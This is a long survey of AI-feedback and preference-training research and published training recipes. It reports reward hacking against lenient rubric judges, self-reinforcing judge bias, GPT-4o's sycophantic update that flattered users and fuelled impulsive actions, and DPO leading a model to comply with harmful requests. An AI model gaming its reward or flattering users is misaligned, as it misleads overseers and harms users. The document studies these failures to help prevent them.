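The case for AI labels rests largely on cost. At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4, including a second call with the two responses in reverse order, and $0.67 from Google Cloud's human annotation service. Labelling 92,000 pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with human annotators. The estimate excludes annotator training and the higher pay of experts, and both prices are now three years old.

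### Gains from a stronger teacher

An AI judge that is more capable than the policy could help much more simply by writing answers for the policy to copy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open models learnt from GPT-3.5's answers during supervised fine-tuning and then from GPT-4's preferences. The second stage might look useful only because GPT-4 was a better teacher than GPT-3.5.

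The experiments compared RLAIF with supervised training on several base models, using one set of prompts. RLAIF fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses to the rest. This typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points compared with supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers. But supervised training on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the supervised answers and labelled the pairs, the DPO stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

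GPT-4 judged the models trained on GPT-4's answers, and Claude judged those trained on Claude's, so any preference a judge has for its own style would inflate the scores of supervised training, which copies those answers. No human raters compared the responses. The experiment also used a single round of offline DPO on pairs that each contained one answer from the teacher, and online training might have produced larger gains.

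Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that depends less on the judge. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preference labels for the student's own responses improved the student, but copying the teacher worked better. The student rarely produced anything as good as the teacher's typical answer, so preference training had few good responses to reinforce. Copying should lose its advantage once the student sometimes beats the teacher, or when no stronger teacher exists.

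Lee and colleagues' small labeller had no such advantage over the policy, so its 68% win rate counts against the claim that a stronger teacher explains all of the improvement. Part of Sharma and colleagues' argument may still apply, because the supervised summariser learnt from Reddit users' summaries, and people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' in 79% of comparisons. A policy fine-tuned on summaries from PaLM 2 Large would have been a harder baseline to beat, but Lee and colleagues didn't train one.

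### Models that judge their own answers

In the d-RLAIF run on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy had the same weights. People still preferred the trained policy to the original in 66% of comparisons. The judge had no ability that the starting policy lacked, so this result fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is often easier than generating. The published length correction doesn't cover this run, so longer answers could explain some of the gain.

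The judge's weights stayed fixed in that experiment. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes self-rewarding language models, in which the policy assigns its own rewards as it trains. The policy may become a better judge as it improves. But if training makes it favour long answers, it will also favour them when it judges the next batch. No outside label corrects this bias, so it can grow, whereas a frozen judge's faults stay the same.

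### Random error and shared bias

People often describe human labels as noisy but unbiased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. The distinction matters because collecting more labels reduces random error but not a bias that all the labels share. If the random errors of single labels have a standard deviation of s, the random error in the average of n independent labels has a standard deviation of s/√n, so four times as many labels halve it.

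Averaging more labels from a biased judge can make the result more likely to be wrong. Suppose response A is better than response B by half a point, but the judge adds one point to B because it is longer. B then leads by half a point on average. If each judgement also has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single label favours B 60% of the time, the average of four labels 69%, and the average of 16 labels 84%. Without the bonus for length, the same percentages would favour A.

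Lee and colleagues had the judge write several rationales for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences. Going from 4 rationales to 16 should have halved the random error from sampling, but agreement with human labels changed by at most 0.4 points. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore have come from errors the judge repeated each time or from errors in the human labels. The individual samples were also worse. Averaging 16 rationales at the highest sampling temperature gave 72.8% agreement, compared with 78.0% for a single rationale written without random sampling. Bai and colleagues, however, found a small gain from averaging over five rationales.

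Human labels are biased too. Bai and colleagues' early labellers rewarded evasive answers because of how their instructions were worded, and collecting ten times as many labels under those instructions would not have reduced the bias. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, correcting for length cut RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%, which suggests that the human raters favoured longer summaries. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer summaries can contain more information. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, votes from Chatbot Arena volunteers made models less safe.

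A bias in an AI judge affects more of the data than the same bias in one human labeller. If the judge is biased against bullet points, that affects every pair, whereas a labeller who dislikes them affects only their own share of the data, and other labellers' tastes may offset the effect.

### Position, length and own outputs

AI judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time. PaLM 2 Large did so for 18% of pairs, Small for 21% and Extra-Small for 56%. In these cases, Large nearly always chose the first position, while Small and Extra-Small nearly always chose the second.

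Averaging the two orders removes most of this bias, because position has nothing to do with quality, but it leaves the labels for the affected pairs close to a coin flip. If they were exactly a coin flip, the smallest judge's 62.7% agreement would imply about 79% on the pairs where order made no difference, compared with 84% for the largest judge. Most of the small judge's shortfall would then come from position bias, and a developer could do well by discarding the pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. This estimate is rough, since an average of two probabilities still carries some information. It is consistent with another of Lee and colleagues' results, that a reward model trained on the small judge's labels reached 66.4% accuracy, above the labels' own 62.7%, although the two figures may come from different sets of pairs.

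Length is harder to deal with because it can't be swapped between the responses, and it is sometimes a sign of quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five AI judges. They measured the length of its answers on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Before training, 4% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. Afterwards, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b.

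A length penalty with GPT-4o-mini reduced the average answer length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, while the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Training with LoRA shortened the answers about as much and left the score unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty moved the problem to another trait, and neither result rules that out here.

A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. Song reports that developers respond by using a judge from a different family, but does not quantify the bias. None of these experiments isolates it either. Measuring it would require judge and writer models from several families, with human labels to separate biased preferences from correct ones.

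### Rubrics as rewards

A judge model asked only for an overall score applies its own criteria. A rubric lists the criteria for a particular prompt and gives each a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria from reference answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the judge's scores. In one version, the judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one essential criterion, one important criterion and one pitfall, a response that misses only the important criterion scores 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. In the other version, which worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.

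The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts after training on other prompts from the same benchmark.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

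Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric without one raised it by 8.1, and the two together raised it by 12.0. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference, but the rubric's lead in this table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers did at least as well as human-written ones, so the reference answer seems to be the expensive human contribution.

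HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the test closely resembles the reward. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method beat overall scoring by only 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Supervised training on expert answers came last here, in contrast to Sharma and colleagues' results. Expert answers may leave out points that a rubric counts, whereas GPT-4's answers already had the style its judge preferred.

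### Exploiting the judge and the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways in which a rubric reward can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be poor. Their reference judges were three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first compared cheaper judges with the majority vote of these three on medical answers. The last two columns are shares of all criteria, so each row adds up to 100%.

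| Judge | Agreement | Credited wrongly | Rejected wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The weakest judge wrongly credits more than a third of the criteria but hardly ever wrongly rejects one. Random errors could be this lopsided only if nearly all the criteria were unmet. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini also erred mostly by being too lenient, wrongly crediting 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejecting 4.4%.

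Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, separately, with gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

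Some of the rise could occur even if the policy hasn't learnt to exploit the judge, because errors make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements run out. The HealthBench scores, for which neither judge supplied the reward, are better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it was still rising at the last checkpoint. Each set-up had only one training run.

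Training with a better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. The three reference models preferred the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. AI judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the starting model's shorter answers is more convincing than a preference for longer ones would have been, though no people checked it.

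Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the balance of criteria in rubrics. About 90% of the weight in theirs went to things that an answer should contain, and less than 9% to truth or to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for what to contain, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of those for truth and things to avoid. They didn't test whether a different balance would prevent the problem.

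They also found a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. Within each run, its course had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the reference models. The score from a weak training judge didn't show when to stop, since it kept rising to the end. But a narrow gap means only that the policy has absorbed the rubric, so this method can't detect an incomplete rubric.

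### Using more than one judge

In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' experiments, HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which of five judges supplied the reward, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The rubrics were the same throughout. Training on the average of the scores given by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 obtained by using each judge alone. Averaging could help when judges have different faults, because it halves a fault that only one of the two has, but the reward then contains a fault that the other judge alone would not have introduced.

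Dropping the responses on which the two judges disagreed most, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. The method drops a response by replacing its reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which makes its GRPO advantage zero. The best score, 0.364, came from a different pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, when each rating was weighted by the judge's confidence and the most disputed responses were dropped. With the weighting alone, that pair reached only 0.330. The published error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu, Harrington and colleagues did repeat the training with five seeds, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The test half of that benchmark has about 99 questions, so the lead is less than one question.

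Disagreement between AI judges reveals only the errors they don't share, as with ensembles of reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in about seven times as many cases as gpt-oss-120b, but that the types of error, such as accepting an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion, occurred in nearly the same proportions. A second judge may therefore share many of the first one's weaknesses even if it is a different model.

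Some criteria don't need an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks each criterion as checkable or fuzzy. A program compares dates, mathematical expressions, lists and similar items with known values, and the AI judge handles only the criteria that require understanding language. This removes the judge's errors from the checkable part of the reward, as long as the program extracts the right item from the response.

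## What published training recipes show

Developers who release a model's weights often publish a report on how they trained it. These reports show which methods developers chose for models they wanted people to use, often much larger than those in the controlled comparisons. The reports rarely isolate the effect of a single method.

Two recipes from 2024 set the pattern for open models. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes six rounds of training. In each round, people compared responses, and a reward model fitted to their choices was used to pick the best of several samples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then trained the policy with DPO on recent comparisons. Its developers also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. They added a small supervised loss on the chosen responses, partly to keep the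 probability of those responses from falling, a problem that Razin and colleagues studied under the name likelihood displacement.

Tülu 3 replaced most human comparisons with comparisons made by an AI judge and added a training stage. It used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Olmo 3 and the value of the preference stage

The Allen Institute for AI kept that order for its next models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) contains the most detailed public measurements of what each stage contributed. In the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, the larger of two Qwen models wrote every chosen response and the smaller wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared them. The developers had used an AI judge before, but that method needs responses from many different models, and few reasoning models have publicly available reasoning.

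The last stage uses a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. About 80% of its 105,000 prompts concern mathematics, code or precise instructions, where a program can check the response. The rest are general chat, and an AI judge scores the responses to them from 0 to 1.

The developers measured what DPO added by running the RLVR stage on the 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO before it. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks.

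| Starting point | Before RLVR | After 1,000 steps of RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so the two stages seem to teach mostly different things. However, each score comes from a single run, and one science benchmark, GPQA, accounts for a third of the 2.2 points. After RLVR, the model without DPO outscored the model with it on two of the ten benchmarks, by 0.2 and 0.5 points, although *Olmo 3* states that this never happened. A longer RLVR stage might change these results. The developers later continued a 32-billion-parameter run to 2,300 steps, and its performance was still improving when they stopped.

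When the developers fine-tuned an earlier 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and it did worse on every benchmark. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the average to 72.9, so the gain did not come from copying a better model. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that copying GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as learning from its preferences. The results may differ because of what the models had already learnt. Olmo 3 Think had been through supervised training on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning written by strong models, and the developers suspect that the Qwen responses were weaker than those.

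The result also qualifies Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs work better when the supervised model wrote at least one of the responses, since Olmo 3's supervised model wrote neither. A very large gap in quality between the responses may make up for this, although nobody has tested the two factors together.

Contrast between the paired responses also mattered for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning. The developers updated their AI-labelled pairs by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using stronger models to write the responses, but this did not help.

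| Preference data for DPO | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak writers added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model's response against small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two kinds together | 60.4 |

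The developers conclude that judged pairs and size-based pairs complement each other, but most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Adding judged pairs to size-based ones raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by 17.4 points, and the average score on the other eight benchmarks by only 1.0.

Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept rising, so the developers tuned the dataset size like any other setting. They also removed chat pairs whose two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model trained on the filtered pairs performed better after reinforcement learning. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

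The stage-by-stage scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show where preference training and reinforcement learning pull apart.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
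| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the mathematics score but reversed over a third of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, even though the training mix for Instruct models included chat prompts with responses scored by an AI judge. The 7-billion-parameter version lost only 2.4 points on AlpacaEval. In a separate experiment on the Think model, training on instruction following alone lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on a mix of tasks preserved them. Mixing tasks therefore helps, but evidently doesn't always prevent the loss.

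### Preferences inside reinforcement learning

Other developers have dropped the separate DPO stage and now train on preferences during reinforcement learning, alongside verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's work in January 2025 contributed much to this shift. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason by applying GRPO to a pretrained model, with rule-based rewards that depended only on the answer and its format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because it had found they could lead to reward hacking in large runs. It also abandoned rewards for single reasoning steps, partly because it is hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate one is correct.

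Rule-based rewards alone did not ensure readable output, so for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered benchmark performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes GRPO training that combines rewards from rules, a reward model fitted to human preferences, and an AI critic. The report calls the robustness of this mixture crucial. Its published curve shows performance rising with the reward for about 1,000 steps, with no clear sign of reward hacking, but that run covered only instruction following.

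*GLM-5* (2026) keeps the three-part system. It explains that a trained reward model gives a steady signal and is efficient to train against, but is more prone to reward hacking than the alternatives. Zhipu also includes human-written responses in training to make the model's style more natural.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi, comes closest to training in a single stage. After brief supervised fine-tuning, one reinforcement learning run covers code, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. The policy writes 16 solutions to each prompt. A test can show only whether a solution passes, so AI graders also compare the 16 solutions and favour the better and more efficient ones. This brings relative judgements back into tasks that a program can check. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run and the smaller one from 48.7 to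 65.7. These gains reflect the whole run, so they don't show how much the graders contributed.

### Specialists merged by distillation

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final training stage that uses on-policy distillation in place of the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. In the distillation step, more than ten of these specialists act as teachers for one student.

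The student generates a response, and a teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training minimises KL(π ‖ π_E), where π is the student and π_E the teacher, with a weight for each teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the log-ratio is +0.69 and training raises the token's probability. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is −1.10 and training lowers it. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one score per response.

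The method is closer to preference optimisation than it looks. Put DPO's implicit reward for the teacher, β log[π_E/π_ref], into the shared objective:

E[β log(π_E/π_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_E)

The reference model cancels out of the objective, so distilling from one teacher is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-ratios as the reward. The student also learns whatever the teacher learnt from preferences, including its biases.

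Xiaomi introduced a version with several teachers in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). According to *MOPD* (2026), which tests the method, the 309-billion-parameter student matched or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. With a smaller Qwen student, training was smooth when the teachers shared the student's origin but became unstable with outside teachers, and one run with outside teachers collapsed after about 18 steps.

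The two companies disagree about how to estimate the divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that using sampled tokens alone often makes training unstable, so it compares the full distributions over the vocabulary. *MOPD* reports that a policy-gradient version worked about as well as one that uses the most probable tokens, as long as the teachers had the same origin as the student. DeepSeek's student is far larger and has more teachers, which could explain the difference.

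Meta uses distillation earlier in the sequence. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the larger Muse Spark as the teacher, and states that this consistently improved the later results, but gives no figures alongside the claim.

DeepSeek has also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to respond and to judge at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* says the resulting scores are highly robust and the method needs minimal human annotation, but gives no comparison with a conventional reward model alongside those claims.

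| Report | Date | Source of preferences | Optimiser | Where verifiable rewards enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | People | DPO, in rounds | No separate stage |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Mostly an AI judge | DPO, then PPO | After DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | None | GRPO | Throughout |
| *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | People and AI | GRPO | Mixed with preference rewards |
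| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | Size of the writing model; AI judges | DPO, then modified GRPO | After DPO |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Reward models and AI judges | Reinforcement learning | Mixed with preference rewards |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | The policy as judge, with rubrics | GRPO, then distillation | In training the specialists |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | October 2026 | AI graders comparing solutions | Policy gradient on groups of 16 | Main reinforcement learning run |

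### Why developers choose a recipe

The table is weak evidence that GRPO produces better models than DPO from the same preferences, because developers adopted GRPO largely for tasks where a program checks the answer. DPO can use such checks only after someone has turned the results into preference pairs.

Developers also choose training methods for convenience. Meta cited compute as a reason for choosing DPO over PPO, and the lack of open reasoning models influenced how the Allen Institute built its preference pairs. The Olmo developers write that reinforcement learning experiments took too long and cost too much for them to test every choice. They developed the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one, and they dropped the KL penalty partly because others had done so. Better software later cut one of their runs from about 15 days to 6, which lets a team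 test more options even though the algorithm itself is no better.

Successful releases are also a selected sample. A team that tried PPO with a poor value model and gave up will usually publish only the recipe that replaced it.

### What closed developers disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish less about how they train their production models. Anthropic described Constitutional AI in detail, but for a research model from 2022. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. The announcement doesn't specify the optimiser or the share of labels that come from people.

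Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF with RLHF, again on research models. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions both verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models, but gives no breakdown of the two.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the company's training process. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The account doesn't specify the algorithm, the weight of each signal, or how much of the scoring AI models do.

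### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI wrote that account because an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

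The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said user ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

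A small change in weights alone can have this effect. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points lower on user ratings. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points, but if they are 60% and 40%, the flattering one leads by 0.2. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the ratings remains unknown.

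Automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the bias of the new reward and was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were favourable. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

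Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the system prompt.

Sycophancy can also grow without any ratings from users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B after each training stage and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on the size-based pairs, which contrast responses from a larger and a smaller Qwen model, produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. No judge compared the size-based pairs, so a judge's preference for flattery can't explain that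 part of the increase. The larger Qwen model may agree with users more readily than the smaller one, so that the contrast teaches agreement along with ability.

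## Interpretability used to inspect preference data and reward models

Researchers can trace a trait by training separate models on different parts of the data, as in the Olmo 3 sycophancy tests, but they have to suspect the trait first. They have also used interpretability tools to search the paired responses, the reward model or the policy for traits that nobody suspected. None of this work rewards the policy for particular activations.

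### What preference datasets favour

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between chosen and rejected responses without listing candidates in advance. They turn both responses in a pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features then represents each difference using about four of them. GPT-5 describes each feature from five pairs in which that feature is strong. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. The embeddings come from a separate OpenAI model, so the features describe the data, not what any policy or reward model learnt from it.

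They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
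| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Chatbot Arena voters penalise refusals while HH-RLHF annotators penalise compliance with harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. Features can also mislead, as the sustainability result shows. About 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalise such advice even where it is relevant.

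The features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing.

In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, voters had mostly chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence that training on those votes had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers. But 46.2% is still poor, and they didn't test a policy trained against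 the corrected reward model.

### Tracing a behaviour to training pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) look for the preference pairs that caused a change in a model's behaviour. They studied OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO data contains 378,341 pairs of responses, written by 20 language models and graded by GPT-4o. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO.

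The method compares two differences in activations:

v_behaviour = a(response after DPO) − a(response before DPO)

v_pair = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

Here a is the supervised model's activation at one layer as it processes the response, averaged over the response's tokens. Xiao and Aranguri averaged v_behaviour over 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, then ranked all the training pairs by the cosine similarity of v_pair to that average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Swapping a pair's labels reverses v_pair, which flips the sign of the pair's score.

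To check that the average vector represented the behaviour, they added it to the supervised model's activations. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on prompts without one. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for four ways of choosing the pairs. The gradient method estimates how much each pair pushed the model's weights towards the behaviour.

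| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient method | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| AI judge of toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

These results come from retraining the model, so they are much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between features and labels. They are weaker evidence that activations are the best way to rank pairs. The activation method did best with 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better with 3,000, and swapping 12,000 of its pairs had little effect. Removing random pairs should barely change the rate, yet it ranged from 6.67% to 8.18% when this was done, so retraining alone may shift it by a percentage point or so.

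Swapping 30,000 labels at random also reduced the harmful rate, to 4.96%, so part of the drop to 1.66% may depend little on which pairs the method chose. Both kinds of swap lowered the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from 72.5% to 68.2% with the chosen swaps and 68.5% with random ones. Removing the top 30,000 pairs gave a score of 72.9%.

Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking the dataset at $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the AI judge. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, they generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from both versions of the model, and scored all 3.2 million. Scoring that many at the AI judge's price per response would cost about $2,100. Ranking with activations is therefore cheap only for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour.

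The researchers also grouped random prompts and training pairs by similarity, to find behaviours without knowing what to look for. The behaviours they found included bold section titles, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. According to the paper, this technique uncovered the formatting problem. But *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, says the researchers first noticed the problem because many prompts in a public collection shared an unusual format. It doesn't claim that grouping alone would have found it.

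Dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four source models gave the largest reduction, to 1.17%. That would remove about 37% of the data if all 20 models contributed equally, while dropping 30,000 pairs removes 8%.

Many of the top-ranked pairs look mislabelled, because the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Others are debatable: in one of the top five, a poem mocking a public figure's looks is chosen over a refusal, and in one of the bottom five, a refusal is chosen over a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. A developer who swaps labels by rank is also choosing how often the model should refuse.

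### Safety features in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, read the activations of the reward model itself. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the activations. For each feature they computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

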